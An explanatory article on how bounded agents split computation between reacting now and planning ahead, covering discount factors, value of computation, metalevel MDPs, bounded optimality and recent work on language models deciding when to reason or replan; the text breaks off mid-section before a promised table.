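# How a bounded agent should divide computation between the present and the far future, and what discount rates do to its plans

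## What does an agent decide when it divides computation between the present and the future?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a robot or even a thermostat. Choosing a good action takes computation, which uses time, memory and energy. A *bounded agent* has too little of these to work out the best action exactly, so it has to divide its computation between responding to what it observes now and simulating what may happen later. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied how to do this well, mostly using different terms.

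A robot with one processor carries parcels across a busy yard, where forklifts and people cross its path. The processor can analyse camera images and make the robot brake or swerve when something comes close. It can also plan a route to the far gate that avoids the loading bay. While the robot plans the route, it checks the forklifts less often. If it only watches the forklifts, dodging them may lead it into a dead end behind a row of containers.

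*Agent Design Space*, a textbook section on AI, describes a similar delivery robot that meets a person in its way. Finding the best way around the person, if there is one, takes time, so the robot may do better to act quickly and recover from an imperfect move. Even simply stopping carries some risk, because the robot's momentum prevents it from stopping at once and people walking behind it may run into it.

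### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how fast it is going, and where the forklifts are. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left or waiting. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the immediate result was (for example, +10 for a delivered parcel and -500 for a collision). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

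The same action in the same state can lead to different results. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, gives the example of an agent that takes action 2 in state 65 twice. Once it gets a reward of 7 and lands in state 15, and once it gets 5 and lands in state 44. A full description of the problem therefore needs *transition probabilities*, the chance of each next state given the present state and the action. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) says the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

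The agent plans with a *model*, its own representation of how the world changes and what rewards follow, because it rarely has the true MDP. The robot's model might include the yard's layout and a guess at how often a forklift leaves each bay.

The robot can use its processor in two ways. *Reactive computation* maps the current observation to an action without simulating any later step. For example, the robot brakes when an object is within a metre. *Planning* uses the model to simulate the consequences of possible actions before the robot acts.

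The computation needed for planning grows quickly. Suppose the yard is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, which the robot shares with two forklifts. Each of the three machines can be on any of 400 squares, which makes 64 million states, and a complete policy needs an action for every one. The robot could instead plan only from where it stands. But with five possible moves at each step (four directions and waiting), there are almost 10 million sequences of ten moves and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty, not counting what the forklifts might do.

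Reactive computation can serve distant goals well if a designer, or earlier learning, has already built the foresight into the rule. *Agent Design Space* gives the example of the module that keeps a legged robot upright. The module has to work forever, since a robot that stops balancing falls over, so the textbook gives it an infinite planning horizon. If the yard robot had the best policy for all 64 million states, it could look up each action and never need to plan again, but somebody would have to compute that policy first.

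### The discount factor and the discount rate

Most planners do not count all rewards equally. They multiply a reward's weight by a number between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. This number is the *discount factor*, written γ (gamma). If R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. As γ approaches 1, a reward far away counts almost as much as one now.

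Economists usually state the same weighting as a *discount rate* r, a percentage per period, where γ = 1/(1 + r). At a rate of 5% a year, the discount factor γ is about 0.952, so 100 units of benefit next year count as much as 95.2 units today.

The *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a simulation runs or effectively counts. A common rule of thumb is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, because the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to this number. A reward of 1 at every step forever is therefore worth as much as the same reward over 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted steps.

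| Discount factor γ | Discount rate r per step | Horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Small changes in γ make large differences to the horizon. In all three rows, a bit more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, but some planning programs still treat it as a cutoff and simulate only that many steps.

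The time horizon set by a discount factor depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a robot that chooses ten actions a second and a century for a government that makes one decision a year.

### Three decisions that look like one

"Thinking about the future" covers at least three decisions. The robot or its designer must decide how to split computation between watching the traffic and planning the route, how many steps the route simulation should cover, and how much a delivery this evening should count relative to a delivery now. People often confuse these decisions, partly because a single setting of γ can affect all of them. A lower γ puts less weight on late rewards, so the planner can stop its simulation earlier, which leaves more computation for watching the traffic.

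An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how the best plan depends on both the horizon and the discount factor. An agent chooses once among three paths, and the following rewards fit the totals they report. The short path has two empty steps and then gives a reward of 2 per step forever. The middle path has five empty steps and then gives 10 per step, and the long path has six and then gives 11 per step. If the agent counts only the first five steps, the paths are worth 6, 0 and 0, so it should take the short one. If it counts all steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the middle path is narrowly best. A slightly higher γ changes the choice, because the long path is best once γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909. The short path is best whenever γ is below about 0.585.

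Now suppose that the agent gives distant rewards nearly full weight, with γ = 0.999, but simulates only five steps. It will still take the short path, because the rewards on the other two paths never appear in the simulation, and raising γ further wouldn't change that. Another agent might simulate a thousand steps with γ = 0.5. It finds the large rewards but discounts them to less than the small early ones, so it also takes the short path. A longer simulation would fix the first agent but not the second, which already finds the large rewards and would need a higher γ to choose them.

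An agent also has to decide how to split its computation between the present and the future. A robot can weight future outcomes sensibly and simulate the right distance ahead, but still collide with a forklift because it was simulating when it should have been looking. *Agent Design Space* lists planning horizon and computational limits as separate dimensions along which agents vary. It also points out that the parts of one agent can have different horizons. A delivery robot's balance module runs indefinitely, while its module for bringing someone coffee looks ahead only until the coffee arrives.

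### Two roles for one number

A discount factor can define how much future rewards matter, or it can be a setting of the planner. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the two. The *evaluation discount factor* is part of the problem. It is used to judge the agent's results, and the planner cannot change it. The planner uses the *guidance discount factor*, which may be lower, while it searches for a policy.

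In the three-path example, suppose the robot's owner judges results with γ = 0.99 while the planner searches with γ = 0.9. The planner picks the middle path, which is worth about 951 by the owner's standard, while the long path is worth about 1,036. The lower γ therefore loses around 8% of the achievable value. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on what the robot did with the computing time it saved. If the owner had also scored the results with γ = 0.9, the loss would not have shown up, because the middle path is the best one by that measure. So an engineer who lowers γ to speed up a planner should keep the old value for scoring.

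Jiang and colleagues note that if the model is exact, saving computation is the only reason to plan with a lower discount factor than the one used for evaluation. But when the agent has estimated its model from limited data, planning with a lower discount factor can improve the results even if computation is unlimited.

Work on learning agents does not always make clear which role γ plays. Kaelbling and colleagues offer three readings of it: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. The first two belong to evaluation, because an interest rate or a risk of death can be a reason to value later rewards less. For example, a robot with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step has a γ of 0.99 and an expected working life of about 100 steps. The mathematical trick does not reflect what anyone values. Similarly, *An introduction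 to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) first uses γ to stipulate that immediate rewards should matter more than distant ones, then gives another view in which γ is simply a tool for reducing the variance of learning methods, meaning how much their estimates change from one sample of experience to the next.

For long-term questions, it matters a great deal why someone discounts later benefits when evaluating outcomes. One person may discount next century's benefits because they might never arrive. Another may give them less weight only because they come later, which philosophers and economists call *pure time preference*. Both can use the same γ, but only the second has taken a position on whether lateness in itself makes an outcome less important.

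### Where the problem came from

In classical decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theory does not account for the computation needed to find that action. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed instead a model of choice for organisms with limited computational ability. He later coined the term "bounded rationality" for this programme, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to a 1957 publication. His best-known proposal is *satisficing*, in which the decision maker sets an aspiration level and searches only until an option meets it.

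In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage described a problem for the classical theory in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. To obey the theory fully, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

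The statistician I. J. Good thought one could at least state the aim. He distinguished ordinary ideal rationality, which he called "type I", from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (papers from 1952 and 1971, cited in Doyle 1998, *Bounded Rationality*).

In AI, the question became pressing in the 1980s. Schut and Wooldridge recount in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that, until about the middle of that decade, most designers of intelligent agents assumed an agent should generate a plan more or less from first principles. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and others objected that this kind of symbolic reasoning was too slow for real environments, and that much everyday behaviour seems to arise from simple reactions to the surroundings rather than deliberation. Many researchers then turned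 to hybrids of the two, which need some way of deciding when to reason and when to react.

Dividing computation between the present and the future is a case of *metareasoning*, which means deciding which computations to run and when to stop and act. Eric Horvitz developed algorithms that an agent can interrupt at any time and that give better answers the longer they run, as did Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as something like an action, worth taking only if the expected improvement in the agent's choice exceeds what the agent loses by taking the time to compute.

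But metareasoning is itself computation. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the ideal sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. They were also dissatisfied with programs that merely reach the right answer eventually, such as a chess program that finds the best move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose *bounded optimality* instead, which applies the choice to whole programs rather than single actions or computations. The yard robot's designer would look for the program that does best on the robot's actual processor, among the actual forklifts in its yard, and that program might do very little route planning.

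## When is one more computation worth its cost?

Suppose the yard robot can take either of two routes to the far gate. Route A is worth 10. Route B is worth 5 if a loading bay on the way is blocked and 13 if it is clear, and the two are equally likely, so the robot's estimate for B is 9. Without more computation, the robot takes A and gets 10. If it first runs a simulation that shows which value B has, it can take A when B is worth 5 and B when B is worth 13, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 13 = 11.5. The simulation raises the expected value by 1.5, so it is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.5.

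### The value of computation

Russell and Wefald put this reasoning into a general formula. In the version that De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) give in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, the *value of computation* (VOC) of running a computation c with beliefs b is

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ EU(a | b′) − maxₐ EU(a | b) ] − cost(c)

b stands for the agent's beliefs, the probabilities it currently gives to whatever affects its rewards. EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a under those beliefs, and max picks the best action. b′ stands for the agent's beliefs after the computation. The agent can't know b′ in advance, so the E in front averages over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The cost must be in the same units as the utility. For the robot, it might be the battery charge that the simulation uses plus the loss from arriving later.

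In the example, the best action is worth 10 before the simulation and either 10 or 13 after it, so the VOC is 1.5 minus the cost. If several computations are available, the agent should run the one with the highest VOC. If none has a positive VOC, it should stop computing and act.

All of the benefit comes from the chance that the result changes the choice. If the simulation could only show B to be worth 8.5 or 9.5, the robot would take A either way, so the simulation would be worth nothing. If it could show B to be worth 1 or 17, the expected gain would be 3.5, although B's average value is still 9. Ignoring the resources the simulation uses, the expected gain is never negative for an agent whose beliefs are right on average, because the agent can still take A if the result doesn't favour B.

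Choosing computations well can save a great deal of work. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Garry Kasparov's match against the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three, yet Deep Blue won by only 3.5 to 2.5.

Which option an agent should simulate first can depend on the value of its other options. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three options. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chance, and the value of option 3 is already known. A simulation costs 0.2 and reveals the exact value of option 1 or option 2. If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should start with option 1, because even if option 2 turned out to be worth only 0.25, the agent would have no reason to switch to option 3.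 If option 3 is worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, even though option 1 is more uncertain, because it can fall back on option 3 if option 2 is worth only 0.25. So an agent can't choose the best simulation by scoring each option on its own.

Many game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate using algorithms designed for *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hay and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because a gambler pays for every pull of a bad machine, but simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit algorithms therefore simulate poor-looking moves too rarely, and they have no rule for when to stop simulating and move. The rules that Hay and colleagues derived from the value of computation did better than a standard bandit algorithm, both on one-off choices and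 in the board game Go.

### Why looking one computation ahead fails

The formula above treats each computation as if it were the last. Suppose that route A is still worth 10, but the estimate for route B starts at 8. The robot can run up to two simulations, and each raises or lowers the estimate by 1.5 with equal probability. After one simulation, the estimate for B is either 9.5 or 6.5. The robot would take A in both cases, so the formula values the simulation at minus its cost, and the robot runs no simulations.

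But two simulations can change the choice. A quarter of the time, both raise the estimate for B, bringing it to 11, which is 1 more than A. The expected gain is therefore 0.25. If the robot always runs both simulations, this is worthwhile only if each costs less than 1/8. The robot can do better by stopping if the first lowers the estimate, since B can then reach at most 8. It then runs 1.5 simulations on average, which is worthwhile if each costs less than 0.25/1.5, or 1/6.

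One can find such rules by treating the choice of computations as a separate decision problem, called a *metalevel MDP*. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are "compute" and "stop and act". Each computation has a negative reward equal to its cost, and changes the agent's beliefs according to known probabilities. Stopping ends the process and gives a reward equal to the expected utility of the best action under the current beliefs.

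The metalevel MDP for the two-simulation problem is small enough to solve by hand, working backwards from the end. The table below assumes that each simulation costs 0.1.

| Estimate for route B | Simulations left | Expected value if the robot stops | Expected value if it computes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 1 | 10 | 10.4 | Compute |
| 6.5 | 1 | 10 | 9.9 | Stop |
| 8 (start) | 2 | 10 | 10.1 | Compute |

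When the estimate is 9.5, another simulation moves it to 11 or 8, so computing is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 10.4. At the start, computing is worth 0.5 × 10.4 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 10.1, slightly more than the 10 from taking A at once.

According to Callaway and colleagues, Russell and Wefald's definition of the optimal choice already covered such sequences. It counts the improvement from running a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The one-step formula is an approximation that is much easier to calculate. It is correct when returns diminish, meaning that each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. In Callaway and colleagues' example of returns that don't diminish, an emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and failing to evacuate a city that is then hit is very harmful. A single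 simulation may not show with enough confidence that a city is safe, while two or more could.

Hay and colleagues prove that in any state where the one-step rule computes, the best policy computes too. The rule may therefore stop too early, but it never continues when it should stop.

They also prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information (the expected gain from learning everything relevant) divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information would add 1.5 and each computation costs 0.1, the best policy runs no more than 15 computations on average. A single run can still go on much longer. For example, suppose an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with one whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. If the cost of a simulation is low, the agent should keep simulating the uncertain option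 while its successes and failures are nearly equal, which can last for any number of simulations.

Callaway and colleagues trained a program to choose computations without solving the metalevel MDP. They reasoned that the true value of a computation, leaving costs aside, lies between the gain from one computation and the gain from perfect information. The program estimates this value as a weighted mix of the two and learns the weights by trial and error. In one test, it predicted which of two outcomes would occur, earning +1 if right and −1 if wrong. It could first make up to 29 noisy observations, each at a cost. The learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the optimum. At every observation cost for which the best policy made more than one observation, it beat the one-step rule by 6.78% to 35.8%.

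When each computation carried a penalty of 0.1, the one-step gain alone predicted the true value exactly. When the penalty was 0.001, most of the weight went to perfect information instead. Looking one computation ahead is thus least reliable when the penalty is small, because the best policy then often involves many steps. This was a toy problem with a known optimum, though, and real planners rarely have one to compare against.

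A one-step rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that the one-step assumption is untenable in general. But their program for the board game Othello, which used the assumption to choose its search steps, soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips branches that can't affect the chosen move. Their program also examined significantly fewer positions, and both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

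### Why the exact answer is usually out of reach

Solving the metalevel MDP exactly would avoid the early stopping of one-step rules, but Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that this is very hard even in simple cases.

In one of their examples, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities before morning. It has an algorithm for improving each city's routes, and it knows exactly how much money any amount of computing time would save in each city. With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5, for instance with three hours on city 1 and two on city 2. With six hours, it can save 4 by using them all on city 3. The extra hour changes the whole allocation because the algorithm has to run for a long time on city 3 before it produces its savings.

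Conitzer and Sandholm prove that problems of this kind are NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The allocation problem becomes easy if returns always diminish, but they point out that returns often don't. Many algorithms have a setup phase that brings no improvement, and some get stuck, then make progress again after switching to another search method.

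In another example, the best first test depends on how many tests there is time for. A robot finds a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0, but a wrong guess destroys the robot. It can test whether it is inside a building, whether a dropped object makes a sound, and whether it can walk around the gap. If there is time for only one test, the robot should check whether it is indoors, since no other single test can reveal what the gap is. If there is time for two, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test. This gives an expected utility of 5/12, compared with at most 1/3 for starting with either of the other tests.

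Problems of this type are PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that deciding which of several possible actions to evaluate first is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even if each action needs only one test and is worth −1, 0 or 1.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) presents a result that sounds more encouraging. In its model, an agent uses a planning algorithm to solve an MDP. At each step, the agent can run the planner a little longer or take the action the planner currently recommends. The paper proves that finding the best way to alternate between the two is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end.

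This doesn't contradict Conitzer and Sandholm. Lin and colleagues consider only whether to keep running one given planner, not which of many computations to run. They also measure difficulty relative to solving the original MDP in full, which may take far too long. If an agent can run 20 tests, and each is either not yet run, passed or failed, there are 3²⁰ possible belief states, or about 3.5 billion, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be very slow.

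Lin and colleagues themselves call exact metareasoning utterly impractical. To write down the metalevel problem, the agent may have to run the planner until it finishes, and by then it has already solved the original problem. It also needs to know in advance how the planner will progress, which it usually doesn't. And since metareasoning takes noticeably more computation than the planning it controls, the agent also has to decide how much time to spend on metareasoning.

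They therefore fall back on a one-step assumption. At every step, their agent estimates the gain from computing once more and then stopping. Because it repeats the estimate at the next step, it can keep going if computing still looks worthwhile. In their experiments, this worked best on problems where good metareasoning could help a lot.

### The regress objection

The last of these difficulties leads to an old objection that a rational agent can never start if it has to justify every computation by another computation. Suppose the robot spends one second deciding whether to simulate route B for three seconds. Working out whether that second was well spent takes time too, and so does deciding whether to work it out.

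Philosophers have mostly given one of two answers, which *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad) calls the way of weakening and the way of indirection. Weakening means asking less of a rational agent, so that it doesn't have to optimise at every level. Indirection means judging behaviour by the process that led to it. Thorstad considers the same two answers to a related puzzle, that it sometimes seems rational for a bounded agent to deliberate in a way that leads it to act irrationally. For example, the robot in the two-simulation case, using the best stopping rule, may give up on route B after one bad result, even if a perfect simulation would have shown B to be better.

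*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), by Horvitz and Breese, gives a more practical answer. Time an agent uses for metareasoning is no longer available for carrying out a solution, so Horvitz and Breese look for the best split between the two. If the top-level decision is simple enough to take a small, constant amount of time, the regress stops there. For example, suppose the robot has 60 seconds and can choose a good stopping time with a calculation that always takes half a second. The designer can check once, in advance, that the calculation leads to better use of the remaining 59.5 seconds. This works only if the robot's planning is regular enough for such a simple calculation to predict its progress.

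Bounded optimality, which the yard robot's designer used to compare whole programs, avoids the regress in another way. Russell and Subramanian argue that the regress starts with optimising each decision separately. An agent that seeks the best sequence of computations for a decision has no good reason to accept a worse one, even if finding the best takes far too long. Under bounded optimality, the designer instead chooses the program that produces the computations. Some program must do best on a given machine in a given environment, so bounded optimality is always achievable. That program might use the one-step rule, a fixed time limit or no metareasoning at all, and it doesn't have to work out while running whether that method is best.

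Choosing among programs can also give different answers from choosing among actions. Russell and Subramanian use the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players with unlimited reasoning ability play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. But Abraham Neyman proved that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

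I think bounded optimality is the best reply to the regress in principle, but it leaves most of the practical work undone.

Finding the program also takes computation, but the designer can do this search once, before the robot starts work, and every later decision benefits from it. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs, but only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility.

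### Language models that choose when to reason

Large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, face the same choice. They produce text in small units called tokens, and they often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. Each token takes computing time and money, so a model should write a long chain only when doing so is likely to improve the answer.

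In 2024, De Sabbata and colleagues built the value of computation into a model's training. They gave each chain of thought z, for a question x with correct answer y, the reward

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − k × (number of tokens in z)

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and k is the penalty per token. A chain that raises this probability from 25% to 50% scores log 2, or about 0.69, before the token penalty. One that raises it from 90% to 99% scores only about 0.10, so a long chain on an easy question scores badly.

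The training used questions on school science, common sense, mathematics and logic. For each question, the model wrote four chains of thought. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and ran this cycle five times. They compared the results with those of STaR, a similar method that selects chains only by whether the answer is correct. The table below shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B, the larger of their two base models, and for a version its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

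| Method | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no extra training | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |
| Instruction-trained version | 60.9% | 270 |

The model clearly used fewer tokens than STaR, by about a third, but the difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. The model also wrote shorter chains for easy questions than for hard ones, so it hadn't just learned to write less everywhere.

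This method avoids the one-step problem because it rewards a complete chain rather than each token separately. A token that is useless alone can still be worth generating if later tokens build on it. But the reward can only be calculated when the correct answer is known. After training, the model relies on what it learned about which questions need more reasoning, and doesn't calculate the value of its next computation.

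How a model starts its reasoning can matter more than how long it continues. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite experiments in which models that began with a poor approach seldom recovered and lost nearly 20% in performance. Oh and Gobet propose that a model should judge how hard the task is and choose a strategy before it starts on a solution, as people often do, but they haven't tested the proposal.

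An agent that takes many actions in a row also has to decide when to replan. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025, revised February 2026), Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues describe the benefit of replanning as the expected reward under the new plan minus the expected reward under the old one. They weigh this benefit against the tokens used, the time spent planning, and the instability caused by changing plans too often. In their experiments the environment waits while the agent plans, so planning time carries no penalty, whereas the forklifts around the yard robot keep moving while it plans.

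The researchers first tested Llama-3.3-70B, without further training, in two environments. One was a maze-like network that the agent could only partly see, and the other was Crafter, a simplified version of the video game Minecraft where the agent must survive, gather resources and make tools. They told the model to plan before every action, every second action, every fourth action and so on, or never, and ran each environment with 100 random starting conditions. In both, the model did best at an intermediate frequency. In the network, it turned back most often when it planned before every action. Tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text-based game showed a similar pattern, although the best frequency varied.

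Frequent planning lowered the scores even though they didn't include the cost of tokens. In the theory, a computation can't do harm apart from its cost, because the agent keeps its old choice unless the new one is better. But a language model tends to follow the plan it wrote most recently, even if the previous plan was better, so an extra plan can make its decisions worse. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that longer text may also draw the model's attention away from the most important information.

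When told to plan only when necessary, the model often planned at every step or not at all. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then practised the game by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each token of planning. A model that could choose when to plan did better than one that never planned, but it did worse if the imitation stage was skipped.

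The trained 8B model scored 0.387, slightly above the untrained 70B model's 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens, but only the smaller model had practised Crafter. It also significantly outperformed a fairer comparison, an 8B model trained in the same two stages on the same actions with all the plans removed. The planning model still had trouble writing good plans, as well as deciding when to plan. With plans written by people, it completed the game by collecting diamonds, which it never managed with its own plans.

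When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty on planning tokens, the trained agents wrote fewer and shorter plans but didn't lose much reward. The researchers think the agents had begun to absorb planning into their learned parameters, so the agents could act well without writing a plan. If so, training had replaced some of the planning with reactive computation.

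## When should an agent look again before planning further?

Before it acts, the yard robot can run another simulation or make another observation. A simulation works out what follows from facts the robot already has. For example, it can use the map to work out that the route through the warehouse is 40 seconds faster than the road. Only an observation can add new facts, such as whether someone has closed the warehouse door since the robot last passed.

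The *value of information* is the expected improvement in an agent's choice from an observation, minus what the agent loses by looking. The value of computation has nearly the same formula. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, credit Ronald Howard with formalizing the idea of value of information in 1966. The two values diverge when computation takes few resources. An agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from another simulation, since it would already have worked out everything that follows from what it knows, but it could still gain a lot from a new observation.

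### The door example

Suppose the robot has already planned the shortest route to the far gate, which goes through the warehouse door. The door is blocked with probability 0.3, and if it is, the robot needs a detour, which takes 6 units of time and battery to plan. Looking at the door takes 1 unit.

Planning the detour first always takes 6 units. Looking first takes 1 unit, plus another 6 only if the door is blocked, for an average of 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8. These figures leave out driving time. If the detour also takes longer to drive, the case for looking is stronger, because a robot that never looks takes the detour even when the door is open.

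Looking first saves 3.2 units here because the robot usually turns out not to need the extra planning. In general, if a look takes L units, planning takes D units and the door is blocked with probability p, the robot should look first when L is less than (1 − p) × D. With the numbers above, that means looking first whenever a look takes less than 4.2 units. If a look takes 1 unit, the robot should look first unless the door is blocked more than five times in six.

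The order reverses if looking is slow. If the robot has to drive around a row of containers to see the door, at a cost of 5, looking first costs 6.8 on average. The order also reverses if looking is hard to undo. If the robot can see the door only from the bottom of a one-way ramp, and getting out again costs 12, looking first costs 1 + 0.3 × (6 + 12) = 6.4 on average.

Planning first can also show the agent where to look. If the building has four doors, checking them all takes 4 units of effort, but a rough simulation that takes 1 might show that only one door matters. If the robot is charging and has nothing else to do, planning the detour may have almost no downside, while an early look could be out of date by the time it leaves.

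Sometimes the robot should drive straight to the door without looking or planning first. If coming back from a blocked door costs 2, driving straight there costs 0.3 × (2 + 6) = 2.4 on average, slightly less than looking first.

### A controller that learns when, where and how long to plan

*Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) uses a similar example, a robot in a building with doors it can't open. The paper's controller can put off detailed planning until the robot has seen more.

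Like Lin and colleagues' agent, the controller decides at each step whether to run a planner a little longer or act. When it runs the planner, it can also choose a setting that trades plan quality against speed. How much the robot loses by planning depends on where it is, and its situation may change while it plans. For example, a current may carry an underwater robot away.

This is a metalevel MDP, and solving it from scratch for every new problem would take far too long. Budd and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose between planning and acting, based on summary features of the planner's internal state and a short description of the problem. They trained it on 10,000 randomly generated problems and tested it on 1,000 others. Most of the computation for metareasoning happens during training, so the robot needs little computation to consult the network.

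The researchers compared it with three other methods: Lin and colleagues' one-step controller, a learned controller from the researchers' own earlier work that plans only at the start, and, simplest of all, a fixed ratio of planning to acting. For the fixed ratio, they reported the results of whichever ratio did best.

They measured *excess cost*, which is how much a method's cost exceeds the expected cost of the best policy if planning were free. For example, if the new controller's cost were 20% above that ideal, a method with 37% more excess cost would be about 27% above it.

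In the obstacle task, an agent drives across a grid to either of two finish lines. An obstacle may block the nearer one, and the agent finds out only by driving through the area or hitting the obstacle. The agent does best to make a simple plan for the nearer line, then plan the longer route in detail only if the obstacle is there.

On average, excess cost was 37% higher for the one-step controller than for the new controller, 30% higher for the controller that plans only at the start, and 51% higher for the best fixed ratio. The new controller spent significantly more time planning when the obstacle was present, and it did the extra planning after the agent reached the obstacle. Part of its advantage came from choosing the planner settings. Without that choice, it did 18% worse but still significantly outperformed the one-step controller.

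The radiation task tests where an agent should plan. A robot crosses a grid with varying radiation levels and tries to keep its total exposure low while planning and moving. The one-step controller had 2.4 times as much excess exposure as the new controller, and the controller that plans only at the start had 2.9 times as much.

The one-step controller takes into account the radiation at the robot's current position, but not that planning a few steps later may expose the robot to less. In one run, the new controller planned briefly at the start, moved the robot to a low-radiation square and planned for longer there. It then planned only once more in a journey of 80 steps. The new controller did about equally well on this task when it couldn't choose the planner's settings, so most of its advantage came from choosing where to plan.

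These are large differences, but Budd and colleagues designed both tasks to show the benefits of mixing planning with action. The new controller must also be trained on thousands of problems like those it will face, while the one-step controller needs no training. And the new controller can't make the planner choose a place just because planning there carries a lower penalty. If the only low-radiation square is off the planned route, the robot never goes to it.

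The most important limit is the assumption that the planner has an accurate model. In the obstacle task, the agent doesn't know whether the obstacle is there, but its model includes the possibility. The yard robot's model, however, might treat the warehouse door as permanently open. Its simulations would then never end at a closed door, so they would give it no reason to look. Budd and colleagues describe metareasoning with an uncertain model as largely an open problem.

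### How discounting affects looking

Looking again uses resources now and benefits the agent later, when it makes a better choice. A low discount factor therefore makes looking less attractive, even if the agent can plan far enough ahead to foresee the benefit.

Cooper and Velasquez tested this with agents that minimise *expected free energy*, a quantity from active inference, a theory of perception and action. In their tasks, minimising it means maximising expected reward plus a bonus for each expected reduction in uncertainty. They compared these agents with planners that searched equally far ahead but valued information only for the reward it would bring.

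In the diagnosis task, the agent must identify which of four conditions is present. It can run two kinds of test, each 80% accurate and costing 1, as often as it likes. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50. In the bandit task, one of four slot machines pays 10 and the others pay 1. The agent can inspect any machine for 0.5, again with 80% accuracy, before it picks one. The table shows how many looks the information-valuing agent took and how its success rate differed from the reward-only planner's.

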